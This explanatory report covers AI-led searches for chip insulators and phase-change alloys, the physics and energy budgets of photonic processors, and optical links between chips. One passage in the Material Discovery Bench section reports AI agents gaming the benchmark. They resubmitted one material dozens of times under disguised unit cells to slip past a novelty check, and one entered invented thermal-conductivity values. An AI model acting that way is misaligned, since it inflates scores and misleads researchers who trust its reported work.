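Li Huiyu's account does not mention AI, and niobium phosphide and niobium arsenide were already among the standard candidates that Tyner and colleagues compared with their own. Adrien (2026) reports in *Ce matériau devient un meilleur conducteur lorsqu’il est miniaturisé* that Cornell researchers made niobium arsenide nanowires that also conduct better as they get thinner. IBM and Samsung have made progress with similar materials.

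### Why stacked chips need insulators that conduct heat

Moving data between memory and processor uses a lot of a chip's energy. Stacking the two would shorten the distance and could cut the energy needed to move each bit by a factor of 10 to 100, according to *Material Discovery Bench*, a test that the San Francisco startup Discovered Materials released in August 2026. But heat from the lower chips then has to escape through the layers above, and the insulation in those layers slows it.

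Metals conduct heat mainly through their free electrons. Insulators have almost none, so heat travels through them as vibrations from atom to atom. Vibrations travel best through a regular crystal of light atoms with stiff bonds, such as diamond. Silicon dioxide, the traditional chip insulator, is a glass whose irregular structure scatters these vibrations, so its thermal conductivity is about 1.4 watts per metre per kelvin, roughly a hundredth of silicon's.

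The temperature difference across a layer equals the heat flow per unit area times the thickness, divided by the thermal conductivity. A stack of four chips, each giving off 100 watts per square centimetre, might be cooled only at the top and have 10 micrometres of silicon dioxide between neighbours. The lowest insulating layer carries the heat of one chip and adds 7 °C. The next carries the heat of two and adds 14 °C, and the last carries the heat of three and adds 21 °C. Together they make the bottom chip about 43 °C hotter. An insulator with a conductivity of 20 watts per metre-kelvin would reduce the total to only 3 °C.

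Materials that insulate better electrically tend to conduct heat less well. Manufacturers often add pores to make an insulator low-k, and the pores block the vibrations that carry heat. A search has to find materials that are good enough at both insulating and conducting heat.

### Material Discovery Bench

Discovered Materials gave this search to seven language models. Each worked as an agent for long stretches, producing 30 to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per run. To count, a candidate had to meet all of these conditions in simulation:

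- thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre per kelvin
- dielectric constant below 10 (a measure of how much charge the material stores)
- Young's modulus, its resistance to stretching, of at least 20 gigapascals
- shear modulus, its resistance to sliding deformation, of at least 6 gigapascals
- dynamic stability, meaning that the atoms return to their places after a small push.

The limit on the dielectric constant is loose. Silicon dioxide (silica) has a value of about 3.9, so a material that barely met the limit would store about two and a half times as much charge as silica. That might be acceptable between stacked chips, but the material would slow signals if used between closely spaced wires.

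Together, the models produced over 500 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 4.0 successful materials per run, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 3.4. The models also had to write a recipe for making each material as a thin film. Another language model graded the recipes using criteria from thin-film experts, who also checked its grading.

| Model | New candidates | Recipe critically flawed | Worth trying but unlikely to work | Plausible |
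|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 81% | 18% | 1% (one recipe) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 88% | 12% | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 222 | 96% | 4% | None |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 100% | None | None |

Most of the flawed recipes offered no reasonable route to the intended crystal. Language models have done far better elsewhere than one plausible recipe from over 500 candidates. In the test by Bassen and colleagues, for example, a model wrote working recipes for nine of 12 known oxides. But those were familiar powders, while the benchmark required thin films of crystals with no published recipe to adapt.

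The figure of 500 may also include compositions that were already known. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) reports that the benchmark counted a material as new if there was no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions.

Some models also raised their scores without finding anything new. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. It described several neighbouring unit cells as one larger cell, which the novelty check did not recognise as the same crystal. Claude Opus 5 did this ten times in one run.

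In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, although the instructions asked for measured values only. Its candidates included a series of thin diamond sheets with hydrogen on their surfaces, each one carbon layer thicker than the last. For one sheet, the model entered a value of 660 without calculating it. This looked reasonable because the values it had calculated for the sheets on either side were 684 and 658. The grading software guards against invented values by recalculating thermal properties, but a laboratory that relied on the agent's own notes could waste weeks on a false lead.

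The startup said it would try to make the material with the plausible recipe. It had announced no success by 20 October, according to EconoTimes. The company sells its skill at finding materials and designed the test itself, so an independent version of the test would be useful. The poor results for recipes are more convincing than the high candidate count because they make the approach look worse. Newer versions of several of these models have come out since August and may do better.

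The little evidence since then also comes from the company. Schock (2026), in *1 Mio. Dollar für fünf ungelöste Materialprobleme der KI*, reports that in November Discovered Materials offered $200,000 for solving each of five open problems. One is to find a way to calculate the structure of the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide, and another is to improve DFT. The company first let leading AI models work on each problem for several days with internet access. Its co-founder Advaith Sridhar said they hardly made progress, but the company published no detailed results. These are very hard research problems, so failing at them does not show that AI is bad at finding materials. Solving one could still help every later search, because better DFT data would also improve the potentials trained on it.

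### Dielectrics that reached the laboratory

Machine learning has already led to some new insulators that researchers have made and tested. *בינה מלאכותית סרקה 150 מיליון הרכבי חומרים* (Avi Blizovsky, 2026) describes a search for lead-free ceramics at a university in Seoul. The researchers used language models to extract measurements from 448 scientific papers, then combined the measurements with physical laws to train models that narrowed about 150 million possible compositions to 37. They made two of the 37, and both kept a high dielectric constant at high temperatures.

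This AI-led search produced a laboratory result, and training on measurements avoids some of the errors of DFT. But the ceramics are meant for capacitors in electric cars and power electronics, which should store as much charge as possible, whereas the insulation between a chip's wires should store as little as possible. Materials with high dielectric constants are useful in some parts of chips, such as memory cells, but there they must work as films a few nanometres thick. Thin films often behave differently from solid ceramics, and current leakage that does not matter in a thick piece can ruin them.

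### An alloy that an algorithm found in ten hours

The AI-led search that has come furthest for chips and optics dates from 2020 and concerned phase-change alloys. These alloys switch between a glassy and a crystalline state when a short pulse heats them, and they keep that state without power. The two states affect light differently, so a patch of the alloy on top of a light-carrying channel can act as a switch that keeps its setting. The standard alloy is Ge₂Sb₂Te₅, a mixture of germanium, antimony and tellurium.

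*On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning* (Kusne, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for a mixture with a larger optical difference between its two states. The researchers prepared a wafer with 177 mixtures of the three elements and put it in a powerful X-ray beam. A program called CAMEO chose which spot to measure next. After every measurement, it updated a map of which crystal structures form at which proportions, and the uncertainty in each part of the map. It first chose spots that would improve the map, then concentrated on the regions most likely to contain the best optical properties.

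CAMEO identified the alloy Ge₄Sb₆Te₇ after 19 rounds of measurement, which took about ten hours. Measuring all 177 mixtures would have taken about 90 hours. The optical difference between the alloy's amorphous and crystalline states was up to three times as large as in Ge₂Sb₂Te₅, and the team built an optical switching device from the new alloy.

Researchers chose the three elements and made the wafer before CAMEO started, so the AI's contribution was to save about 80 hours at an X-ray source. Measuring every spot on the wafer would have found the same alloy. Even so, CAMEO avoided most of the problems that GNoME and A-Lab later had. It worked from measurements of candidates that already existed as thin films, so it did not matter whether a calculation had predicted the right structure.

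Wu, Khan and colleagues later used the alloy, Ge₄Sb₆Te₇, to make memory cells about 40 nanometres across, alternating thin layers of it with layers of another compound (*Novel nanocomposite-superlattices for low energy and high stability nanoscale phase-change memory*, 2024). The cells switched in about 40 nanoseconds at 0.7 volts and lasted about 200 million cycles. Pop, who led the niobium phosphide work, also led this project. These are good results for a laboratory device, but a memory chip needs billions of such cells that all behave alike.

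Other optical searches have mostly relied on plain DFT. Svendsen and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Discovery and Experimental Demonstration of Boron Phosphide Ultraviolet Nanoresonators*, calculated the optical properties of 338 two-element semiconductors and insulators to find one that bends ultraviolet light strongly without absorbing it. They chose boron phosphide, made tiny particles of it and confirmed that the particles trap light as predicted. Optical links in data centres use infrared light, so this result is of little direct use to them.

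Photonic chips also need electro-optic materials, in which a voltage changes how fast light travels. Engineers mostly use lithium niobate and barium titanate, both discovered decades before machine-learned searches began. To justify the work of replacing them, a new material would have to respond much more strongly to a voltage and form smooth films that absorb very little light. AI searches have been used much more to predict stability than to predict these properties.

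### What companies use AI for

Funding for AI-led materials searches has grown quickly. In July 2026, the British company CuspAI started an "AI Materials Foundry" with more than 45 partners, including Nvidia, Meta and Samsung, and raised $450 million, according to Dina's *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (2026). The same month, SandboxAQ won $500 million under the US CHIPS and Science Act to develop and use its AI platform for semiconductor materials, according to Evertiq's *SandboxAQ wins $500M award to accelerate AI-led materials discovery* (2026). The award is meant to ease materials bottlenecks and reduce supply risks, so a substitute for a scarce chemical could be valuable even if it didn't make chips faster.

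These sums show that chip companies and governments take the idea seriously, but not that it has produced results. At least one startup, Discovered Materials, says it also has results. It told EconoTimes that it had made and tested thermal-interface materials, which carry heat from a chip to its cooler, and that they performed as well as existing products. It has not said whether any of them came from its benchmark, or how much AI contributed. Chipmakers also have little reason to switch to a material that only matches existing products unless it is cheaper or easier to obtain.

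The strongest claim of adoption by chipmakers comes from Y Combinator, a startup investor that backs the same company. It says in its profile of the co-founder Akash Ramdas that Intel and TSMC have put interconnect materials he discovered at Stanford on their roadmaps. Neither chipmaker has confirmed this publicly, and a material on a roadmap is still some way from production. Ramdas also did this work before the company had its AI agents, so the claim, if true, mainly shows what a skilled researcher could do without them. Fernholz, in *Discovered Materials is playing AI whack-a-mole to hunt cooler chips*, reports Sridhar as saying that Ramdas made perhaps 20 guesses a day during his doctorate, while the agents now make thousands.

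Hemant Mohapatra, who led the investment in Discovered Materials, told Fernholz that the bottleneck is filtering candidates correctly and making them, rather than finding more. Sridhar similarly called laboratory work "the process that cannot be sped up". Judging by self-driving laboratories, this seems too pessimistic, at least for repetitive work.

Companies that supply chip factories have good reasons to use AI on existing processes instead, because they can measure the benefit within weeks. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, describe a contest between engineers and algorithms set up by the toolmaker Lam Research. The goal was to find, at the lowest cost, settings for etching a hole in a simulated wafer. The engineers made faster progress at the start, and the algorithms were cheaper near the end.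 Letting an expert begin and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with using the expert alone. Such work could shorten the years a factory needs to adopt a new material, though it does not discover one.

### Has there been a breakthrough?

Novoselov said at a 2026 forum that he had seen no major breakthrough from AI, which fits this record. He added that many people were still exploring new generations of AI models. Fernholz similarly concluded in August that no material discovered by AI had yet made a commercial impact. The best candidates he could name were a permanent magnet without rare earths, from the company MatNex, and semiconductor materials from Panasonic and Citrine Informatics, none of which was in large-scale commercial use.

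Ge₄Sb₆Te₇ is probably the best counterexample for chips and optics. An algorithm chose it, laboratories built devices from it, and a second research project found a new use for it. Whether it counts as a breakthrough depends on how the term is defined, since it is a new mixture of three elements that engineers had combined for decades, and after six years it has not displaced the standard alloy.

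Other experts in Zhan's report are more optimistic. A Northwestern University professor said that developing an alloy used to take perhaps 20 years and might now take six months to three years. Alloys are a favourable case, because engineers can often adjust the proportions of familiar metals and test the result directly. Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society recalled that the United States aimed in 2011 to cut the time from discovery to use by more than half, and that China later adopted a similar goal. Neither goal has been widely achieved. Much of that effort predates today's AI models, so it is a poor guide to what they will do, but it shows that faster calculations alone did not bring new materials into use much sooner.

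## How photonic processors compute and where their energy goes

A photonic processor mainly multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of numbers (a matrix), and electronics does nearly everything else. In an AI model, the vector holds the data at some point in the network and the matrix holds weights, the values that training adjusts. For each output, the processor multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. Multiplying one input by its weight and adding the result to the total is called a multiply-add, and it counts as two FLOP. Multiply-adds make up most of the arithmetic in a language model, so a device that did nothing else could still be very useful.

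The advantage of computing with light is that many beams of different colours can share a waveguide, the channel that carries light across a chip, without disturbing each other, and they don't have to charge a wire along the way. In *The physics of optical computing*, McMahon (2023) estimates that optics has about 100,000 times the bandwidth of electronics. He calls the speed of light a "neat, plausible, and wrong" explanation for the advantage. Light in a waveguide moves at 30–50% of its speed in empty space, and good electrical lines are about as fast, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026).

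### Multiplying with interference

One family of designs encodes each number in the amplitude of a light wave (the height of its peaks). A delay of half a wavelength represents a minus sign. The basic component is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which mixes two beams. A splitter divides each beam equally between two paths, a phase shifter delays the light in one path, and a second splitter recombines the light from both. Light gets stronger where peaks meet peaks and weaker where peaks meet troughs, so the delay controls how much of each input reaches each output.

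If the delay is an angle θ, and the inputs have amplitudes x₁ and x₂, the outputs are:

y₁ = x₁ sin(θ/2) + x₂ cos(θ/2)

y₂ = x₁ cos(θ/2) − x₂ sin(θ/2)

At θ ≈ 74°, sin(θ/2) is about 0.6 and cos(θ/2) is about 0.8. Ignoring a delay that both outputs share, inputs of 0.5 and 1 give outputs of about 1.1 and −0.2. The device performs four multiplications and two additions as the light passes through it.

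An interferometer can only redistribute light, so the squares of the amplitudes add up to 1.25 both before and after. Most matrices do not preserve this sum, but any matrix can be split into a redistribution, a separate scaling of each beam, and another redistribution. In the example, suppose a dimmer halves the second beam's amplitude and an identical interferometer follows. The dimmer leaves amplitudes of 1.1 and −0.1, which the second interferometer turns into 0.58 and 0.94. Together, the three parts multiply the inputs by a matrix with rows (0.68, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.82).

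Detectors then turn the light into electric current. A detector measures the square of the amplitude, so it can't distinguish positive values from negative ones. Designers may mix each output with a reference beam to recover the sign.

Larger matrices need meshes of interferometers. A 64 × 64 matrix takes about 4,000 interferometers, arranged in two meshes with a row of dimmers between them. *Silicon Photonic Phase Shifters and Their Applications* describes an early neural-network chip that had 56.

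Changing the weights of an interferometer mesh is slow. Zhu and colleagues report that an ordinary processor can take 1.5 milliseconds to calculate the settings for a 12 × 12 matrix, and compact phase shifters then take between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds to adjust. This delay matters little if the weights stay fixed. But transformers, the networks behind language models, also have an attention step, which relates each piece of text to the others. This step multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text. Zhu and colleagues conclude that interferometer meshes are unsuitable for attention.

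### Using colours or open space

Other designs give each input its own colour. Tiny rings beside the waveguide, each tuned to one colour, remove an adjustable share of the light, and a detector adds up what is left. Brightness cannot be negative, so the processor has to handle positive and negative numbers separately. This can turn one multiplication into four, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that it raises hardware and energy needs by a factor of two to four. A newer type, the time-multiplexed crossbar, uses fast modulators (devices that vary the light) for both of the matrices being multiplied, which makes attention possible.

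Free-space designs send light through lenses instead of waveguides. The lenses spread each input over a row of pixels on a panel, where each pixel's weight sets how much light it passes. More lenses then gather the light from each column onto a detector. *Photonic Matrix Computing* points out that these designs can handle extremely large matrices. Each beam meets only one weight pixel, while in a mesh, light passes through a long chain of interferometers and some is lost in each.

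### Where the energy goes

Numbers start and end in electronic memory. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input into a voltage, which a modulator uses to encode the input in the light. After the optical step, an amplifier boosts the detector's signal and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) converts it back to digital form. The laser uses power throughout.

Zhu and colleagues estimate the power of a converter as:

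P = F · 2^b · f

Here *b* is the number of bits, *f* is the number of conversions per second, and *F* describes how good the converter is. Each extra bit doubles the energy per conversion, so a 12-bit conversion uses 16 times as much energy as an 8-bit one.

The laser power needed depends on how much light the components lose. Suppose each interferometer loses 0.1 decibels, or about 2% of the light. If the light passes through 64 in a row, the laser has to supply 4.4 times as much light as a lossless mesh would need. That factor would rise to 19 for 128 interferometers and ten billion for 1,000.

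In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, conversion and modulation used more energy than the laser or data movement. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), which describes a photonic design for image recognition, likewise identifies the analog-to-digital converter as the component that uses the most energy.

The small photonic network in *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) uses about 14.1 watts. Its 200 DACs use 1 watt and its eight ADCs use 0.8 watts, but its laser uses only about 0.05 watts. Processing one image takes 843 nanoseconds and about 250,000 multiply-adds, which works out to 48 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per multiply-add. The paper reports 36.5 picojoules because it leaves out 3.3 watts of interface electronics, and it describes its result as 220 to 330 times better than Nvidia GPUs. However, Microsoft researchers put the latest GPUs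 at up to 4.5 trillion eight-bit operations per joule, or about 0.44 picojoules per multiply-add. By that measure, the photonic network uses roughly 100 times more energy, so the paper's general claim looks wrong. The photonic chip might compare better in a test on this one task, because a GPU would waste much of its capacity on such a small network.

### Why bigger matrices help, and what they leave unchanged

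In an N × N multiplication, *N* numbers enter the optics and *N* come out, but the light does N² multiply-adds. Doubling *N* doubles the number of conversions and quadruples the useful work. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, derive the energy from this. If the weights are already in place, the energy per multiply-add is:

E = (E_load + E_detect)/N + E_optical

The first term is the energy used to get one number into the optics and one out, including the electronic memory access at each end. Anderson and colleagues assume about 1 picojoule per bit for this, or 16 picojoules for an eight-bit input and an eight-bit output. The second column of the table shows this energy divided by *N*, in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule).

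| Matrix size | Getting data in and out, per multiply-add | With weights fetched from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 250 fJ | 550 fJ |
| 128 × 128 | 125 fJ | 425 fJ |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 16 fJ | 316 fJ |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 1.6 fJ | 302 fJ |

Anderson and colleagues put the energy use of digital chips at 300 femtojoules per multiply-add. A 64 × 64 optical matrix would use only slightly less, even if the light required no energy and the weights stayed fixed, while a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix would use far less.

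The last column adds the energy used to fetch weights that do not fit in the optics. A 64 × 64 matrix holds 4,096 weights, but a large language model has hundreds of billions, so weights have to be swapped in and out. Each fetched weight does one multiply-add for every vector that passes before the next swap. The added energy per multiply-add is therefore the energy to fetch one weight divided by the number of vectors per swap, which does not depend on *N*. For illustration, the table assumes 30 picojoules per weight and 100 vectors per swap, which adds 300 femtojoules per multiply-add at every size.

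A digital chip also has to fetch its weights. If that costs it the same, its total rises from 300 to 600 femtojoules, and the advantage of the 1,000 × 1,000 optical matrix falls from 19-fold to less than twofold. With 1,000 vectors per swap, it would be about sevenfold. This fits *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that places the energy benefit mainly at large model and batch sizes. (A batch is the group of inputs that a model processes together.)

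The layout of a large system also affects how much memory access it needs. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) reports that a poor arrangement of 1,024 processing elements can need orders of magnitude more memory access than the task requires. With 64 elements, the difference between good and poor arrangements was modest.

### Noise, size and memory

Photons arrive at a detector at random, so repeated measurements of the same beam differ slightly, an effect called shot noise. With an average of *n* photons, the signal is √n times as large as the noise, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many photons. Telling apart 256 levels takes roughly 65,000 photons, which carry about 8 femtojoules at the infrared wavelength common in fibre optics. Spread over 1,000 multiply-adds, that is only about 8 attojoules per operation.

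The harder problems are stray light, drifting components and imperfect electronics. McMahon writes that any analog computer struggles to exceed an effective precision of about 10 bits. Neural networks can tolerate this limited precision when they run. Anderson and colleagues sampled calculations from a small language model, ran them on an optical bench and used the measured errors to simulate the full model. The simulated model performed nearly as well as the digital version unless the noise was very high.

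Neural networks also need a nonlinear step between matrix multiplications, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. Without it, any number of layers would reduce to a single matrix. Beams of light barely affect each other in ordinary materials, which helps them share a waveguide but makes this step difficult. Most designs therefore return to electronics after every layer and spend energy on conversion each time. Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, describe the field as choosing between larger engines that only multiply matrices and deep networks that stay optical from end to end.

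Optical components are also large. McMahon puts their density on flat chips at up to a million per square centimetre, compared with ten billion for transistors. Heat prevents electronic chips from switching more than a few percent of their transistors at once, so the real disadvantage is smaller, though still serious. Each 128 × 128 core in Lightmatter's processor measures 14 by 25 millimetres, or about 0.02 square millimetres per weight. At that density, a billion weights would cover 21 square metres.

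Finally, no practical optical memory holds billions of numbers until the processor needs them. Phase-change alloys such as Ge₄Sb₆Te₇ can store weights, but they wear out. Memory cells made from that alloy lasted 200 million cycles, which they would reach in just over three minutes at a million weight changes per second.

### What working machines have done

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two photonic processors, one from the American company Lightmatter and one from Lightelligence, whose team is in Singapore. A paper on Microsoft's analog optical computer followed in September.

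| Machine | Tasks | Optical matrix | Precision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | Image recognition, language and Atari games | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit numbers with shared scales | 65.5 trillion operations per second |
| Lightelligence's PACE | Optimisation problems | 64 × 64 | One-bit inputs, eight-bit thresholds | 5 nanoseconds for one type of problem |
| Microsoft's analog optical computer | Small images, curve fitting and optimisation | 16 × 16 | Nine-bit weights | 20 nanoseconds per pass |

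Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) describes the most complete of these processors. It ran standard models, including the language model BERT, that had not been retrained for the hardware, and came close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital systems. The processor has a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors, so most of its components are electronic. It uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power.

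Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports on both *Nature* chips. The headline is fair about the accuracy of Lightmatter's chip but not about its speed or energy use. Lightmatter's processor does about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's Rubin does about 1.6 trillion at sixteen-bit precision, even after counting its share of the energy used by everything else at the site, and one Rubin is as fast as 61 Lightmatter processors. The comparison is rough because Rubin is newer and the number formats differ. It also favours Lightmatter, whose figure excludes the server around the processor, including its two Intel host processors.

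PACE solves a different kind of problem, called an Ising problem, which is a search for the best combination of many two-way choices. It passes light through the same matrix repeatedly, and electronics adjust the values after each pass until they settle. Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem 500 times faster than the best GPU-based systems. This comparison covers only speed on one kind of problem, and Dumé gives no power figure for PACE, so the energy use of the complete computers can't be compared from this report. Each pass takes a few nanoseconds, so a problem that needs many passes would take longer than five nanoseconds. According to Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, the optical calculation takes only 0.15 nanoseconds, so electronics probably take up most of the time in each pass.

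Microsoft's optical computer doesn't convert signals to digital form between passes. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which 16 tiny lights shine through a panel of weights onto 16 detectors. Analog electronics then applies the nonlinear step and drives the lights again. The loop repeats until the signals stop changing, which also helps correct noise. On images of handwritten digits, the 256-weight machine gave the same answer as its digital simulation 99.8% of the time. Running 16 networks in turn raised the total to 4,096 weights. But a digital layer with 12,544 weights first shrinks each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers.

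Kalinin and colleagues project that a machine with 100 million weights, drawing 800 watts, would perform 500 trillion operations per joule, over 100 times as many as an existing GPU. That machine has not been built, and the projection assumes components that run at 2 gigahertz, whereas the lights in the current machine have a bandwidth of 0.2 gigahertz. The current machine also takes about 180 nanoseconds to reach an answer, then measures it for 6,400 nanoseconds to reduce noise.

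In 2026, photonic hardware advanced more in usability than in scale. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that fits in a standard server rack and connects to PyTorch, the software that many AI researchers use. Its optical matrix has nine inputs and three outputs, so it holds 27 weights. In November, the German company Q.ANT ran a language model on its photonic processor and an AMD GPU together. The optics performed Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, in place of a computationally demanding attention layer. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* calls this a first but gives no speed or energy figures to compare with those of a GPU alone.

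Zhu and colleagues simulated a time-multiplexed photonic crossbar that used less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200, a GPU from the generation before Rubin. Their estimate is more complete than most because it includes the laser, converters and memory. But it comes from a simulation, and Zhu also led the design of the crossbar.

### Why training is harder than inference

All these machines ran inference on trained models. Training usually relies on backpropagation, in which the computer runs an example through the model and stores the output of every layer. It then compares the final answer with the correct one and works backwards, using the stored value that passed through each weight to calculate how much that weight contributed to the error. The computer can adjust the weights only after this calculation.

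Training removes much of the advantage of optics. A network with 100 layers has to keep 100 sets of intermediate values, so the processor must measure the light after every layer, convert the results and write them to electronic memory. The weights also change after every batch, so they cannot stay fixed in the optics for long.

Limited precision is another obstacle to training. With eight bits, a weight between −1 and 1 can change only in steps of about 0.008. An adjustment of 0.0001 would round to zero, even though thousands of them in the same direction should change the weight. Digital chips can do many of the multiplications with four-bit numbers, as Rubin does, because they keep more precise copies of the weights and add up the adjustments there. A photonic processor could do the same, but the digital copies would require more conversion and memory access. Analog errors can also build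 up as the calculation works backwards through the layers.

Most groups therefore train on a digital computer and transfer the finished weights. Microsoft trained on a "digital twin", an accurate simulation of its hardware. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese scientists ran an AI program on a virtual light-based computer system* that a Chinese team did the same in June 2026.

Researchers have trained small networks directly on optical hardware. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate for inference* describes a device with only two modulators, a laser and a detector. The device was trained to classify images of 112 × 112 pixels. It processes numbers one after another, at 120 billion operations per second, and can update its weights 60 billion times per second. Rubin, however, performs over 30,000 times as many sixteen-bit operations per second.

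In November 2026, researchers at the University of Tokyo and the telecoms company NTT reported a way around the storage problem. *These Japanese Researchers Hope AI Developers See the Light* (Wanjek, 2026) describes their system, a laser and a 200-metre loop of optical fibre. The natural behaviour of light in the loop replaces the usual web of connections, and the training method does not need a record of every intermediate step. The system learned to identify handwritten digits with about 97% accuracy, though this is an easy test that many weak methods pass. In simulations of other image tasks, the approach needed up to nearly 90% fewer calculations than conventional networks. Because the saving comes from a different kind of network, ordinary chips might benefit from it too. Nobody has shown that the method works for language models.

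Cheaper inference could still speed up AI research, because AI uses inference when it designs chips or proposes experiments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task, also uses a lot of inference to produce those attempts. A photonic inference processor could help there if it could load new weights quickly enough.

### How good could photonic processors get?

Anderson and colleagues make the most ambitious case for optics. Wider models have larger matrices, which spread the energy used for conversion over more multiply-adds and also reduce the light needed for each one. They estimate that optics could run models with about 500 billion weights using 100 times less energy than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. For a model with four quadrillion weights, the advantage would exceed 8,000-fold.

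To reach the 100-fold gain, an optical processor would have to multiply a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix by a vector every 0.1 nanoseconds. Individual components are already efficient enough, but nobody has combined that size, speed and efficiency in one machine. Lower precision would help. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, going from eight bits to four cuts the energy of each conversion by a factor of 16, and AI developers are already moving to four-bit numbers.

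But digital electronics is improving too. Anderson and colleagues cite a tenfold gain in the efficiency of digital AI chips every seven years. That is about 27-fold over ten years, which would shrink a 100-fold advantage for optics to roughly fourfold. They expect optics to keep a larger lead because it would also benefit from better converters and memory. That is reasonable, but those improvements would have to come from electronics.

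Memory is a stronger objection. If multiplication accounts for half of the energy a computer uses, eliminating that energy use would only halve the total. An optical processor would also need about the same high-bandwidth memory, which is the largest component cost of today's AI chips. Large gains are plausible for running wide models with fixed weights and big batches, but much less so for training. No machine has yet shown a whole-system energy advantage over a current GPU for either use.

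### What customers can buy

A few photonic computing products exist. Lightelligence's *PACE® 2* describes an accelerator card, released in 2025, with a 128 × 128 optical matrix and eight-bit output. Q.ANT launched its second-generation processor the same year and gives developers access to its hardware through a pilot with the hosting company IONOS. In the second half of 2027, Q.ANT plans to sell systems that combine this processor with a newer version.

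Nobody has reported training a large language model on a photonic processor. Lightmatter, which built the most capable one, describes that processor as research for the future and says its current business is connecting chips with light.

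## Optical links between electronic chips

Lightmatter prioritized connecting chips with light over photonic computing. The business of connecting chips exists because no single chip can train a large model. Developers usually split each copy of the model across a group of chips and have many such groups process different examples at the same time. Chips within a group swap partial results many times per batch. After each batch, the groups average their calculated weight adjustments so that all copies of the model stay identical.

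Suppose 72 GPUs in a rack share a model with a trillion weights, or about 14 billion each. At two bytes per weight, the adjustments on each GPU come to 28 gigabytes, and a common averaging method makes every GPU send about twice that amount. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), lists the bandwidth of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, the generation before Rubin, as 900 gigabytes per second within the rack and 100 to other racks. At the slower rate, the exchange takes more than half a second per batch. Software can hide some of this delay by sending early results while the calculation continues, but the GPUs have to wait if the network falls behind.

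### Why copper runs out of reach

The fast links within a rack are copper. To send more data over the same wires, engineers make the signal change faster, but copper links weaken faster signals more. The current flows in a thinner layer at the wire's surface, which raises the resistance, and the insulation absorbs more energy. The loss also compounds with distance, so a link that loses 90% of the signal's power in one metre loses 99% in two. As the loss grows, the circuits at each end need more energy per bit to send a stronger signal and recover what arrives.

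At today's 200 gigabits per second per lane, copper cables reach two metres at most, so GPUs that share these links have to fit into one or two racks. Bandwidth per GPU has grown more than elevenfold since Nvidia's first such links, almost entirely because each lane became ten times faster. Doubling lane speed again is hard, so for Rubin, Nvidia instead sends and receives over the same wires at the same time.

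Light loses very little power in a few hundred metres of glass fibre, but an optical link has to convert electricity to light at one end and back at the other.

### Networking's share of power and cost

Data travels between racks through switches, which pass it on towards its destination. A standard network with *L* layers of switches, each with *k* ports, can connect up to 2(k/2)^L GPUs, so two layers of 144-port switches can connect up to 10,368. A cluster of this size needs 216 switches, according to *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* by Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. A cluster four times as large needs a third layer and 1,440 switches in total, nearly seven times as many.

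Patel and colleagues estimate that a three-layer network accounts for 15% of the cost of a large Blackwell cluster and 9% of its power. A fourth layer raises the cost share to 18%. The analyst Stacy Rasgon, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts networking at about 13% of spending on an AI data centre. These modelled estimates agree fairly well. Patel and colleagues' figures cover the networks between servers but not the copper links inside each rack, so moving data uses more than 9% of the cluster's power.

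Optical transceivers, the modules that convert the signals, account for 60% of the three-layer network's cost and 45% of its power, or about 9% of the whole cluster's cost and 4% of its power. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, they would draw 17 of the 435 megawatts.

### Pluggable transceivers

The most mature optical link uses a pluggable transceiver, a module that slots into the front of a switch or server. It replaces copper cables over distances too long for them. The electrical signal first crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of circuit board or cable between the chip and the module. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the module cleans up the weakened signal, and a modulator imprints it on laser light. The module at the far end reverses the process.

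The DSP can use about half of the module's power. Some manufacturers offer modules without a DSP. Patel and colleagues estimate that these modules would cut the whole network's power use by 16%, but few customers have adopted them.

Pluggable modules follow common standards, so customers can choose among many suppliers. A technician can replace a failed module in seconds. The modules are also still improving. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) describes a much denser type with better cooling. DIGITIMES's *Competing Paths in Data Center Optics* (2026) suggests this type could reach mass production in 2027, ahead of co-packaged optics. Its signals would still have to cross the board, however.

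### Google's optical circuit switches

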